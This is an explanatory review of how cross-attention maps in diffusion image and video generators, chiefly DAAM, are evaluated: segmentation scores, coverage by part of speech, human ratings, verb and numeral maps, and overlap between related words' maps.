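Every test described so far scores one word's map at a time. Labelling a whole picture is harder, because each pixel must be assigned to one of several words. Researchers usually test this on real photographs. They compress a photograph into a latent, often add some noise, and run the generator on it for one or more steps with a prompt that names the candidate objects. Each pixel then goes to the word whose map has the highest value there.

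DAAM can do very badly at finding the objects that nouns name. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested it with SDXL on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and reported an mIoU of 5.9%. Yet its mean average precision, which measures whether the object's own pixels rank highest within each word's map, was 75.7%. Most maps were good on their own, but their values weren't comparable between words.

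Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power*, found two causes. First, words for foreground objects get more weight than words for backgrounds. In one example, the lowest value in the map for "cat" nearly matches the highest in the map for "grass". The usual remedy is to rescale each word's map to run from 0 to 1. Second, the start token's share of the weight varies from place to place. Because the weights at each location add up to 1, this variation distorts the words' maps before rescaling.

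Suppose a prompt contains "cat" and "grass", and the weights at two locations are as follows.

| Location | Start token | "cat" | "grass" | "grass" as a share of the two words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat's face | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| lawn | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The raw weight of "grass" is higher on the cat's face than on the lawn because the start token leaves more weight for the other words there. When the start token is ignored and the weight is divided by the total for the two words, as in the last column, it is higher on the lawn. Meng and colleagues apply this correction at every pixel, counting only words with a meaning of their own, and then stretch the maps.

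Instead of taking a plain average over attention heads, they also give a head more weight where its output resembles the whole layer's output. That output includes the value vectors, which DAAM leaves out. They weight the layers automatically too, by how well each layer's self-attention matches the similarities between the image's features.

On PASCAL VOC, the two changes together raised the mIoU from 44.3% to 60.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 51.1% to 65.6% for SDXL, and from 55.7% to 70.7% for FLUX, a newer generator. Before the changes, SDXL did no better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 with hand-tuned layer weights. A better generator can therefore contain more information about where objects are without producing better averaged maps.

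Some errors are harder to fix by rescaling. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ELBO-T2IAlign* that maps tend to fail on objects that are small, partly hidden or rare. In one demonstration, they shrank a toy sloth in a picture, covered part of it, or added copies of other objects to the scene. Each change weakened the match between the map and the toy. Replacing the toy with an okapi, an animal with few pictures in the training data, also gave a poor map. When they tested DAAM on photographs, it scored 48.1% on PASCAL VOC but only 15.0% on ADE20K, which has 150 classes of objects and surfaces.

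Scores are only comparable within one study. Zhou and colleagues report 48.1% for DAAM, but Chakraborty and colleagues report 5.9% on the same dataset. Scores for DiffSegmenter, a method that refines cross-attention maps with self-attention, vary almost as much on PASCAL VOC: 33.4% in *MAVISEG*, 60.1% in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, and 68.7% in *ELBO-T2IAlign*. The studies differ in models, prompts and rules for turning maps into labels. For instance, Zhou and colleagues give the model the names of the classes in each photograph, and Meng and colleagues use GPT-4o to help write the prompts.

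DAAM is now out of date as a way of labelling pictures. *MAVISEG* (August 2026) has the best mIoU on all six datasets in its own comparison of methods that need no extra training, with 57.4% on PASCAL VOC. It uses signals from diffusion transformers, such as the attention maps that *Seg4Diff* (2025) took from a single layer of Stable Diffusion 3. It averages these signals over several denoising steps, compares each location with typical examples of each class, and uses high-confidence locations to influence the results at similar ones.

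Training still makes a much larger difference. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes, *MAVISEG* reaches 29.8%. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.2% for SAM 3, a specialized segmentation model, and 69.9% for Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro after light training to paint each class in a requested color. Neither system had trained on Cityscapes. Attention maps are mainly useful as evidence about how the generator works, and someone who only needs outlines has little reason to use them.

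### Finding an object and causing it

A good segmentation score shows that a noun's map falls on the object the noun names, and DAAM scores well for most common objects. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such maps as a useful signal for attribution but not as true object masks, which fits these results.

But a map can fit an object that its word did not put in the image, as OVAM's map for "mouth" showed. Words also did not produce any of the objects in the photographs used in these tests. Similarly, CLIPSeg outlines the objects in Stable Diffusion's images better than DAAM does, even though it has no access to the generator and so can't show how a word affected the picture.

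Stable Diffusion can separate objects without any words. Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *Diffuse2Seg*, gave Stable Diffusion 2 photographs with an empty prompt and used only its self-attention to outline whole objects and their parts. These unnamed outlines recovered more of the hand-drawn outlines than the previous best method that needs no human labels. A noun's map may therefore look accurate partly because the image features already contain this structure, and the word only picks out one piece of it.

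A segmentation score could also penalize a map that correctly shows a word's influence. The word "surfer" probably affects the waves as well as the person. A map that showed this would extend beyond the surfer's outline and score lower than one trimmed to fit it. The higher score for selected attention heads is therefore not enough to show that their maps are better explanations.

The test also doesn't cover nouns whose objects the model left out of the image, because Tang and colleagues outlined only objects that appeared. If the prompt includes a cat and a dog but the image shows only a cat, the relative threshold still gives "dog" a region, and the score doesn't penalize this. Finding out what a word contributed requires changing the word or its maps and observing how the image changes.

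## How much of the image does each part of speech cover?

Comparing maps with outlines works for nouns but not for most other words, because nobody can outline "of" or a comma in a picture. The first version of the DAAM paper used coverage, the share of the image that lies above the threshold in a word's map, which can be measured for any word. Tang and colleagues generated 500 images from COCO captions, labelled the words with spaCy, and averaged the coverage for each part of speech at a threshold of 0.4.

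| Part of speech | Mean coverage |
| --- | --- |
| numerals and determiners | 16–19% |
| coordinating conjunctions and punctuation | 37–44% |
| all other classes | 28–32% |

Punctuation marks and coordinating conjunctions (such as "and" and "or") covered about twice as much of the image as numerals and determiners (such as "a", "the" and "this"). Nouns, verbs and adjectives differed by four points at most. In the later test with hand-drawn outlines, the average object covered about a fifth of the picture, roughly the same as a numeral or determiner. This comparison is only rough because the two tests used different models and images.

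Tang and colleagues suggested a reason for each unusual class. They thought numerals cover little because Stable Diffusion counts poorly, a weakness it inherited from CLIP. A prompt for "two open laptops" produced four. They suggested that determiners cover little because they add little visible content. They also suggested that conjunctions cover a lot because they help to arrange the objects in the scene, and that punctuation does because it gathers information from the rest of the prompt.

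These explanations don't fit together well. Determiners and punctuation both name nothing visible, yet determiners are at the small end of the table and punctuation is at the large end. If "the" has a small region because it has nothing to show, a comma should have one too. All four explanations also assume that a word with a larger region affects the image more, which coverage can't establish.

### Why coverage is not strength

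DAAM sets the cut-off for each word as a fraction of the highest value in that word's own map. Suppose an image has four pixels and two words have these maps:

| | Faint, even map | Strong, peaked map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | 0.010, 0.009, 0.008, 0.005 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Cut-off at a threshold of 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| Pixels covered | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Total weight | 0.032 | 0.60 |

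The word with the peaked map receives almost 19 times as much weight but covers a quarter of the area. Coverage measures how evenly a word's weight is spread, regardless of how much there is. It can fall when a word receives more weight. If the first value in the faint map rose from 0.010 to 0.030, the cut-off would rise to 0.012 and the other three pixels would no longer count as covered.

A caption in Tang and colleagues' revised paper supports this reading. They warn there that each example map has its own brightness scale and that the comma's map is weak in absolute terms. Punctuation may therefore have high coverage because its maps are faint and even. Similarly, "two" might cover little of the image because its map has a sharp peak, in which case the low coverage would be little evidence that the model ignores the word.

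A comma's map can also have a definite shape even if the comma matches nothing, because a token's weight rises wherever the other tokens score low. If a comma scored 0 everywhere in the earlier "red car" example, its weight would be 0.006 where the start token scores 5 and 0.032 where the start token scores 3. The first weight is less than 40% of the second, so the comma's region would exclude the first location.

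Reporting each word's total weight next to its coverage would separate faint maps from strong ones, but the total wouldn't measure influence. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in newer generators, the amount of attention a token receives doesn't reliably predict whether that token is needed for the image to match the prompt.

Word order might also explain much of the pattern. Captions often open with a determiner or a numeral, as in "A dog running across the field." CLIP's one-way mask limits the vector for that "A" to information from itself and the start token, while the vector for the full stop can include information from the whole caption. Coverage might rise with a token's position, whatever its part of speech. Comparing commas with full stops, or nouns at the start of a caption with nouns at the end, would test this.

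### Number words

If CLIP causes the poor counting, its vectors should contain little information about numbers, and generators with other text encoders should count better. Yue and Vance (2026) provide evidence on both points in *Same Layout, Different Count*. They gave five open generators prompts such as "a photo of twelve [objects]" and changed the number while keeping the starting noise the same. People who didn't know the requested number counted the objects in the images.

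Exact counts are rare above ten, so Yue and Vance also measured what they call order. They took pairs of images that were made from the same noise but contained different numbers of objects, and calculated how often the prompt requesting more objects had produced more. A result of 50% means that requesting a larger number was no more likely to produce more objects than fewer.

| Model | Text encoder | Order, requests for 2–8 | Order, requests for 12–25 |
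| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5, with a summary vector from CLIP | 90% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 80% | 57% |
| SDXL | CLIP | 89% | 65% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3 | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 99% | 78% |

T5, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-VL are language models or, in the last case, a model of language and images. The two generators that don't use CLIP at all do best with large numbers, as the explanation predicts. But they are also newer and differ in many other ways, and SDXL, which relies on CLIP alone, does no worse than the two models that combine it with T5. (These results come from only 16 kinds of object, so most differences between the models are uncertain.)

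A more direct test counts against the explanation. Yue and Vance trained a simple linear model to read the number from the CLIP summary vector in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model correctly ordered 89% of pairs of large numbers that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 98% for small numbers. The vector therefore contained the order of the large numbers, but the generator didn't use it. When they supplied the number through only one of the two encoders, the generator followed small numbers but not large ones, regardless of which encoder they used.

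Two is a small number, though, and these models are all newer than the one that drew four laptops. *CountSteer* (Boo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with requests for one to four objects, and the model drew the right number in only 50% of images. When asked for more than four, it failed almost every time. So drawing four laptops instead of two is an ordinary error for such a model.

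Boo and colleagues also found a consistent difference between the cross-attention queries in images with right and wrong object counts. They interpret this as a sign that the model has some internal notion of a correct count, but since queries come from the image features, the difference may simply reflect how many objects were forming. Shifting the queries towards those of correct images during the first ten denoising steps raised accuracy only from 50% to 54% on 100 test images.

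A numeral's effect may appear in the noun's map rather than its own. *CountCluster* (2025) concludes that the map of the object's word is critical to how many objects appear, and that errors tend to occur when this map doesn't form the requested number of separate bright areas. In "two laptops", CLIP's mask allows the vector for "laptops" to include information about "two", so the numeral could affect the count through the noun.

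In the three models for which Yue and Vance checked the timing, including SDXL, small number words affected the count only in the earliest denoising steps. DAAM adds up the maps from every step, so most of a numeral's map comes from steps in which the word no longer affects the count.

Large numbers in a prompt can also influence an image without conveying their meaning. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, replacing one number above ten with another kept the layout but changed the count almost as much as new starting noise did, and in no consistent direction. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) isolated internal signals in FLUX.1 [schnell] that respond to numerals. According to Yue and Vance, these signals distinguish more objects from fewer but don't carry exact values.

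Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can nevertheless draw large groups. Yue and Vance arranged copies of an object in a grid, added heavy noise and let the model finish the picture. It drew the requested number in 59% of images, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. When the prompt and the grid gave different numbers, the model nearly always ignored the prompt's number. These results all suggest that the layout of the objects determines the count and that number words only weakly influence the layout. The size of a numeral's region doesn't measure that influence.

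### Determiners and prepositions

A determiner can affect a picture through the words around it. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small image generators on simple scenes with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". These models use a transformer instead of a U-Net but still receive the text through cross-attention. They differed only in their text encoders.

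With T5, adding "the" before the second object lowered the share of images with the right spatial relation from 81% to 50%. The extra word shifted the second shape word's vector in a direction that corresponded to "lower left" in the generator, and the objects moved accordingly. With CLIP, the share did not fall (76% without "the", 78% with it). This fits the suggestion that determiners add little in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which also use CLIP-type encoders. The T5 result is partly due to the training captions, which never put "the" directly before a shape. It still shows that a word that names nothing visible can change the layout by shifting another word's vector.

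Prepositions such as "above" and "behind" name relations, so their maps have no object to match. Wang and colleagues found that how a model uses these words depends on its text encoder. In one model, they replaced the encoder with a table that gave every token a fixed random vector plus a code for its position, so no token carried information about any other. The generator then had to get the relation from the relation word itself, which it did mostly through a single attention head. Blocking that head's attention to the relation words cut layout accuracy from 67% to 33%.

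That head's map for "above" was a smooth gradient, brightest at the top of the canvas, and it appeared in the first denoising step, before there was any image to match. It marked where the first object should go, and another head then drew the object there. Such a map would have high coverage. If its values rose evenly from zero at the bottom to a maximum at the top, 60% of the image would pass a threshold of 0.4. Broad coverage can therefore come from either a real layout instruction or a faint, shapeless map.

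With either T5 or CLIP, masking the preposition's vector had little effect on the layout, but masking the second shape word's vector damaged it badly, because the encoder had already copied the relation into that vector. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in the T5 model by subtracting the direction for "lower left" from the second shape word's vector and adding the direction for another relation. The objects moved to the new positions and kept their shapes and colours. CLIP's attention mask allows the same copying because the second shape word comes after the preposition.

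Full-size generators may rely more on the preposition. Wang and colleagues used the pretrained model PixArt-Sigma and masked one word at a time in the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human". The relation words carried most of the spatial information, and the nouns carried some. This result comes from a single prompt, chosen because the model handled it best. Only eight of the 30 object pairs they tried gave results clearly better than failure.

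### Conjunctions and punctuation

The same one-way mask is a problem for the idea that "and" arranges the objects around it. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "and" can't include information about the dog, so it can indicate that something else follows but not how to place the two animals. The vector for "dog" is better suited to specifying the placement.

Punctuation could gather information, since a full stop comes after every word in its sentence. Research on language models makes this plausible. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) concludes that where function words and similar tokens help a language model process context, they do so mainly through the information stored in their vectors. The strength of the effect depends on the model, and the study didn't test image generators. Even if a full stop's vector contains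 a good summary of the prompt, the full stop needn't cover a large region of the image.

*RefAM* (Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more mundane explanation, based on newer generators. It used FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the video generator Mochi to find objects from descriptions, and found that some tokens attract a great deal of attention spread almost evenly over the picture. In 1,000 descriptions, 77% of these tokens were stop words, which in the paper's list include commas and full stops as well as words like "a", "with" and "and".

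Kukleva and colleagues measured the evenness with entropy, which is highest when every location gets the same weight. These tokens scored 8.31 out of a possible 8.32, while words with more content averaged 8.04. A map that even would cover nearly the whole image at a threshold of 0.4. They also report that 88.9% of the attention fell on the background, but this doesn't show a preference for the background, because a nearly flat map will put about that share there whenever the object fills a ninth of the picture.

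The value vectors of these tokens were also about a quarter shorter than those of content words, so the same attention weight would add less to the image features. Removing these tokens' maps didn't make it harder to find objects. This suggests the maps contain little useful information about location, although it doesn't show that the image would be the same without the words.

Other stop words had maps concentrated on parts of the background, such as sky or ground. Kukleva and colleagues used this by adding extra stop words to a description and discarding their maps, which left cleaner maps for the remaining words. On a set of videos, this raised the share of cases where the brightest point fell on the right object from 59.8% to 67.2%. Replacing the stop words with random vectors gave 65.5%, which is about three quarters of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from having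 extra tokens to absorb attention, regardless of their meaning.

These findings may apply only partly to Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. When Kukleva and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 with only its CLIP encoder, their method improved the match with the object's outline by 1.5 points, compared with 5.8 points with T5. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) reported a different pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where maps of tokens that didn't name an item had no obvious meaning but were usually bright around related items. Its only example was "a cat playing chess", where those tokens are "a" and "playing", so it provides no evidence about commas or conjunctions.

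### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No one seems to have published a repeat of the coverage comparison, and Tang and colleagues left it out of both later versions of their paper. They replaced it with human ratings, in which numerals scored lower than nouns, and with measurements of how much the maps of related words overlap.

The overlap figures in the revision allow a rough check of these sizes. On average, 54.8% of a determiner's region lay inside the region of its governing word, usually a noun, and 52.2% of the governing word's region lay inside the determiner's. Both percentages describe the same shared area, so the two regions must have been about the same size. If determiners had covered 16–19% of the image and nouns 28–32%, as in the first version, the first percentage should have been about 1.7 times the second. For punctuation, the two figures were 68.2% and 70.0%, so commas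 and full stops didn't cover much more of the image than their governing words.

These are averages of percentages, so they give only an approximate ratio of sizes. The small regions of determiners seem to have disappeared in the revision, where Tang and colleagues describe articles and punctuation together as attending broadly across the image. By then they had switched to a newer model, and DAAM gave the coarse layers more influence. Either change could have altered the coverage, so the original ranking is best treated as a result for one model and one way of combining its maps.

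## Which parts of speech get maps that people find convincing?

Coverage measures the size of a word's region but doesn't show whether the region is in a sensible place. For the ACL paper, Tang and colleagues asked people to judge the placement. Ratings of maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". Function words got no usable ratings.

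Ratings avoid a problem with hand-drawn outlines. Two careful annotators could outline different regions for a word like "running," but both can still judge whether a finished map suits the word.

### Collecting the ratings

Tang and colleagues took the 14 most common classes of words in COCO captions, as labelled by spaCy, and drew 200 words at random from each, giving 2,800 word-prompt pairs. They generated an image for each pair, varying the starting noise, and made a DAAM map for its word.

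The raters were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each rater saw the image, the map and the prompt with the chosen word in red. They rated the highlighting as a bad, poor, fair, good or excellent reflection of the word. They could also answer that the image was too poor to judge or that the word was too abstract. Each map's score was the median of three people's ratings. Fifty people took part, and none supplied more than 18% of the ratings.

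Tang and colleagues then dropped every pair that at least one of its three raters had called too abstract, which left only six classes with enough pairs. Their mean scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good". Raters gave a score of fair or better more than 80% of the time for numerals and adverbs, and more than 90% of the time for each of the other four classes.

The median hides some disagreement. If a quarter of all individual ratings were below "fair" and raters judged independently, at least two of the three ratings, and therefore the median, would fall below "fair" for about 16% of maps. The published percentages seem to count medians, so a figure just above 80% could come from raters who were dissatisfied a quarter of the time. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the three raters agreed.

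### What the filter removes

The design almost guaranteed that function words would drop out. To catch inattentive workers, Tang and colleagues sometimes asked them about a punctuation mark and removed anyone who rated its map instead of choosing one of the two other answers. A worker who honestly thought a comma's map made sense would have failed this check. Workers also gave many "too abstract" answers for prepositions, conjunctions, particles and articles.

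So the study can't show whether maps for function words are good. In the small generators that Wang and colleagues trained, the map for "above" was informative about the layout, but a Mechanical Turk rater would probably have called the word too abstract.

The filter also affects the classes that remain. If each rater has a 10% chance of calling a word too abstract, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. At 30% per rater, it is 66%. The verbs and adverbs that stayed in the study are therefore mostly ones that are easy to picture. Some raters may also have called a word too abstract because its map was a shapeless blur. That would have removed some of the worst maps and raised the averages.

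Captions of everyday photographs favor concrete words. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and give "love" and "dignity" as examples of words their results may not cover.

### What the example maps look like

Tang and colleagues show one example for each of the six classes. The map for the verb "running" highlights the runner's fists and legs, and the map for the adverb "quickly" highlights the feet and the motion blur on the ground. The map for the color adjective "blue" covers the blue part of a teapot. The numeral's map falls on the edges of some giraffes, a result they call less intuitive.

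In the first version of the paper, Tang and colleagues also found that, in an image of "an angry, bald man doing research", "angry" highlighted the furrowed brow and frown, and "bald" highlighted the bare scalp. In the image with four laptops instead of two, the map for "two" highlighted no particular region.

These adjective maps are unusually tidy. An adjective's map often spreads well beyond the object it describes, though a rater might still rate a map "good" if it covers the blue teapot and some of the table.

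Anyone can check whether the map for "teapot" is on the teapot, but it isn't clear what a good map for a numeral would look like. In "two giraffes", the map for "two" might cover both animals, the gap between them, or the outlines that make them countable. A low rating could mean that the map was poor or that the rater didn't know what to expect. The same applies to adverbs, since a still picture can show "quickly" only through posture or blur.

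Numerals are at the bottom for both ratings and coverage, which was unusually low. Nouns, verbs and adjectives are close together on both measures. Adverbs had low ratings but ordinary coverage. Determiners, conjunctions and punctuation were the other classes with unusual coverage, but they have no ratings. Numerals are therefore the only evidence that small regions and poor ratings go together, and the two measures come from different versions of Stable Diffusion.

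### Would another word's map have done as well?

A rater who approves of the map for "quickly" might approve just as readily if the word in red were "running". Tang and colleagues concede this, but reply that they set out only to show that the maps are plausible, not to compare their quality. They write that without the ratings, the maps for words like "running" and "blue" could have been "meaningless blotches".

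This is a reasonable defence of the study, but it weakens the ranking. If one map could explain two words, a higher or lower average rating for verbs than for adverbs doesn't show that the model handles verbs better. Plausibility is also a modest standard, because a map only has to look right to a person.

"Running" and "quickly" might be expected to have similar maps if "quickly" comes later in the prompt. CLIP's one-way mask passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so the vector for "quickly" can contain much of the verb's content, and its key may then match the same parts of the image. The vector for an adverb placed before its verb would not contain that content. Comparing "a man running quickly" with "a man quickly running" would be an easy test, but Tang and colleagues don't report one.

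The study also has no control in which raters see another word's map, such as the map for "man" shown with "running" in red. If correct maps scored 4.0 and swapped maps 2.0, the ratings would be evidence that maps are specific to their words. A score of 3.8 for swapped maps would mostly suggest that raters accept a highlighted person for any word about that person. This is plausible because different words in a prompt often have heavily overlapping maps.

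A small comparison with CLIPSeg, the model that outlines any phrase, comes closest to a control. Raters gave DAAM's maps an average of 3.4 and CLIPSeg's 2.5, so they didn't approve of everything they saw. DAAM did significantly better on verbs, proper nouns and adverbs, but the two didn't differ significantly on nouns and adjectives. Tang and colleagues say that CLIPSeg couldn't produce viable maps for those three classes, so its lower scores there only show that raters preferred DAAM's maps to failed ones. DAAM's average here is also as low as that of its worst class in the main study, so the two experiments presumably used different samples or rules.

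### Verbs and the places where things touch

Since 2023, several groups have studied where verbs act in an image or video, mostly in generators newer than Stable Diffusion. Some checked their maps against a reference that Tang and colleagues didn't have. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested verb maps against AGD20K, a dataset that marks the part of an object where an action applies. For "hold", this might be the handle of a knife.

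When Flux Kontext, an image editor, was given instructions such as "add a hand to hold the knife", the attention maps for verbs tended to fall on the points of contact, while the maps for object words fell on the objects.

The table compares these maps with those from Cross-View-AG and LOCATE, two methods trained on pictures of people using objects. KLD measures how far a map is from the reference map, so lower is better. SIM measures how much the two maps overlap, up to 1. NSS is the map's average value at the marked places, in standard deviations above the map's mean.

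| Method | KLD | SIM | NSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb maps alone | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
| Cross-View-AG | 1.787 | 0.285 | 0.829 |
| LOCATE | 1.405 | 0.372 | 1.157 |
| Verb maps combined with object parts | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |

The verb maps do about as well as Cross-View-AG, although Flux Kontext had no training for this task. This comparison is better evidence than the ratings, because the reference existed before the maps did and a vague map can't score well just by seeming reasonable. But it doesn't include maps for the object words, so it is hard to say how much of the score comes from the verb and how much from covering the object.

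Zhang and colleagues also show cases where the model failed to draw the requested action but the verb's map was still in the expected place. They take this as a sign that the model has learned where actions happen. It also means that a verb's map can look convincing even when the verb had no visible effect on the image.

*Attention of a Kiss* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the video generator Wan. The map for "kiss" clustered around the lips and faces but was less precise than the maps for objects. The paper describes actions as appearing in "zones of interaction rather than rigid shapes".

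### Verbs without a point of contact

Walking and dancing involve the whole body and need not involve contact with any particular object. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines words for such actions in video generators and reports that plain attention maps were often unclear. The brightest point was much more reliable. In a test on objects, it fell on the right one 95% of the time, but the paper gives no such figure for verbs.

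IMAP uses the attention map only to find its brightest point in each frame, then highlights every location whose image features resemble those at that point. It keeps only the attention heads whose features differ most between frames, on the assumption that these contain the most information about motion.

*I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (2026) tested IMAP on 504 short clips filmed with a stationary camera and chosen to cover 150 motion words, one per clip. An AI model graded the maps on five measures, including whether they marked the right place and the right moment. According to the paper's supplement, plain attention maps averaged 0.35 or 0.36 out of 1 in each of three video generators, while IMAP averaged between 0.54 and 0.62. Making the words compete for each location raised plain attention's score to 0.41 at best.

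These scores are hard to reconcile with an average rating of about "good" for verbs. The models and the graders differ, and a video map, unlike an image map, also has to get the timing right. But plain attention in CogVideoX-5B, one of the three generators, scored only 0.41 even on the measure for place. The simplest explanation is that the raters in the DAAM study were generous, although verbs may instead have clearer maps in Stable Diffusion than in the video generators.

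Jun and colleagues point out another difficulty with making words compete. A patch of the picture can show both a leg and walking, so dividing it between the two words leaves each with an incomplete map. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention has the same problem, since its tokens also compete for weight. In "a man running quickly", the words "man", "running" and "quickly" could all reasonably map to the runner's legs.

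### Removing the verb

Attention maps can only suggest where a verb acts. Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this more directly in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*. They set only the verb's vectors to zero in every cross-attention layer of Wan2.1, a version of the video generator in the "kiss" example, and used a separate model to score how clearly the video showed the motion.

| Verb | Fall in the motion score |
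| --- | --- |
| push | 1.53 |
| bite | 1.07 |
| kick | 0.72 |
| headbutt | 0.56 |
| slap | 0.42 |
| punch | −0.10 |

The average fall was 0.70. For comparison, unaltered videos from another generator, CogVideoX-2B, scored 0.90 on average across a longer list of 20 verbs. Removing "push" clearly weakened the pushing, but removing "punch" made no real difference. Liu and Zhang suggest that other tokens may contain some of the information about a motion, which would explain why the effect varies so much.

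Some of the fall may also occur because any disturbance to the model lowers the score. In a later experiment on five verbs, Liu and Zhang subtracted an estimate of the verb's contribution from the model's output, and the score fell by 1.84. When they subtracted a random change of the same size, it still fell by 1.19.

They also mapped the verb's effect. At each denoising step, they ran the model with the verb's vector and again with an average vector in its place, then measured how much the output changed at each location. In the cases they examined, the largest change was more than 20 times the mean. For "kicking", the change was concentrated on the body and whatever it touched. Verbs therefore seem to act locally, at least within a single step, in roughly the places that the attention maps for "hold" and "kiss" highlight.

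None of these later studies tests adverbs. Jun and colleagues told the model that labelled their videos to leave out modifiers. The rating study and its single picture of "quickly" remain almost the only evidence on how adverbs map onto an image.

### The right place and the wrong action

Walking a bicycle and riding one involve much the same parts of the picture, including the person, the handlebars and the frame. A map that marks this region would look convincing for either verb, but it wouldn't show whether the model could distinguish the two actions.

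Stable Diffusion often can't draw the action a prompt asks for. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *VerbDiff* that version 1.4 tends to draw whichever action is most common for the object. They prompted it for people doing various things with a backpack, made 40 images per prompt, and had another model caption them. Nearly half of the captions contained "wearing", the most frequent verb for backpacks in their collection of real photographs.

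Cha and colleagues also used an automatic detector to check whether images showed the requested action and object. It recognised them in 20.1% of Stable Diffusion's images and 30.0% of real photographs, so Stable Diffusion reached about two thirds of the realistic maximum. Stable Diffusion's figure rose to 27.1% after they trained the model to separate each verb from the most common one and to attend to the region of the interaction.

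One proposed explanation for the less convincing maps of verbs is that CLIP gives more weight to objects than to actions. It gives "a person riding a bicycle" and "a person walking a bicycle" a similarity of 0.95, where identical sentences score 1. If the two verbs reach the U-Net as nearly the same vectors, their maps will probably look alike.

Giving a generator the right location doesn't solve this. InteractDiffusion, an earlier system, receives boxes marking the person, the object and the interaction between them. Cha and colleagues show that it still fails to draw someone walking a bicycle, because the boxes for walking and riding are so similar.

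## What does it mean when two words' maps overlap?

When two words' maps overlap, both words received a relatively large share of their attention in the same part of the image. This can happen because the words are related, such as two words for the same person, but the maps of unrelated words in a prompt also tend to overlap a lot. Tang and colleagues first measured the overlap between words that are linked by grammar. They then looked at prompts for two objects where the image shows only one, and at adjectives that change more of the image than their noun.

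### Three measures of overlap

Tang and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts at random from COCO, generated an image for each with Stable Diffusion 2.0, and used CoreNLP to find the grammatical relations in each prompt. The ten most common relations gave them 8,000 pairs of a governing word and its dependent. They applied a threshold to each word's map to turn it into a region, as in their test on nouns.

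If A is the dependent's region and B is the governing word's region, the three measures are

share of the dependent's region = |A ∩ B| / |A|

share of the governing word's region = |A ∩ B| / |B|

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here |A| is the number of pixels in A, A ∩ B contains the pixels in both regions, and A ∪ B contains those in at least one.

In "kicks a ball", "kicks" governs "ball". Suppose the region for "ball" has 20 pixels, the region for "kicks" has 40, and they share 15. Then 75% of the noun's region (15/20) lies inside the verb's, but only 37.5% of the verb's region (15/40) lies inside the noun's. Together the regions cover 20 + 40 − 15 = 45 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 15/45, or 33%.

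Tang and colleagues call one word's map dominant over the other's when the average shares differ by more than ten points. For a single pair, both shares have the same numerator, so the larger region always has the smaller share. "Dominant" therefore means little more than "larger". Two regions of different sizes would show the same imbalance if they overlapped by accident.

### What the grammatical pairs show

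The table gives the averages in per cent. The examples name the governing word first.

| Relation | Example | Share of the dependent's region | Share of the governing word's region | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| verb and object | chase, ball | 75.6 | 46.3 | 55.4 (misprint) |
| verb and subject | chase, dogs | 76.4 | 63.9 | 52.2 |
| noun and a verb that describes it | man, riding | 67.4 | 79.3 | 55.4 |
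| noun and adjective | shovel, rusty | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
| nouns joined by "of" | pile, oranges | 73.5 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| compound noun | cream, ice | 71.3 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| nouns joined by "and" | cat, dog | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| noun and preposition | table, on | 51.7 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| noun and determiner | dog, a | 54.8 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| word and punctuation | runs, full stop | 68.2 | 70.0 | 49.5 |
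| all grammatical pairs | | 62.3 | 62.0 | 43.4 |
| unrelated words | | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| words for the same thing | man, his | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

The mIoU for verbs and objects can't be right. Two regions together are at least as large as either one alone, so the IoU can never exceed either share, yet 55.4 is well above 46.3. The same number appears in the row for nouns and verbs that describe them, so it may be a copying error. For a single pair, the measures are related by

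1/IoU = 1/(share of A) + 1/(share of B) − 1

Applying this calculation to the averages for verbs and objects gives about 40%. It overestimates the figures in the other rows by at most about four points, so the true figure is probably a little under 40%.

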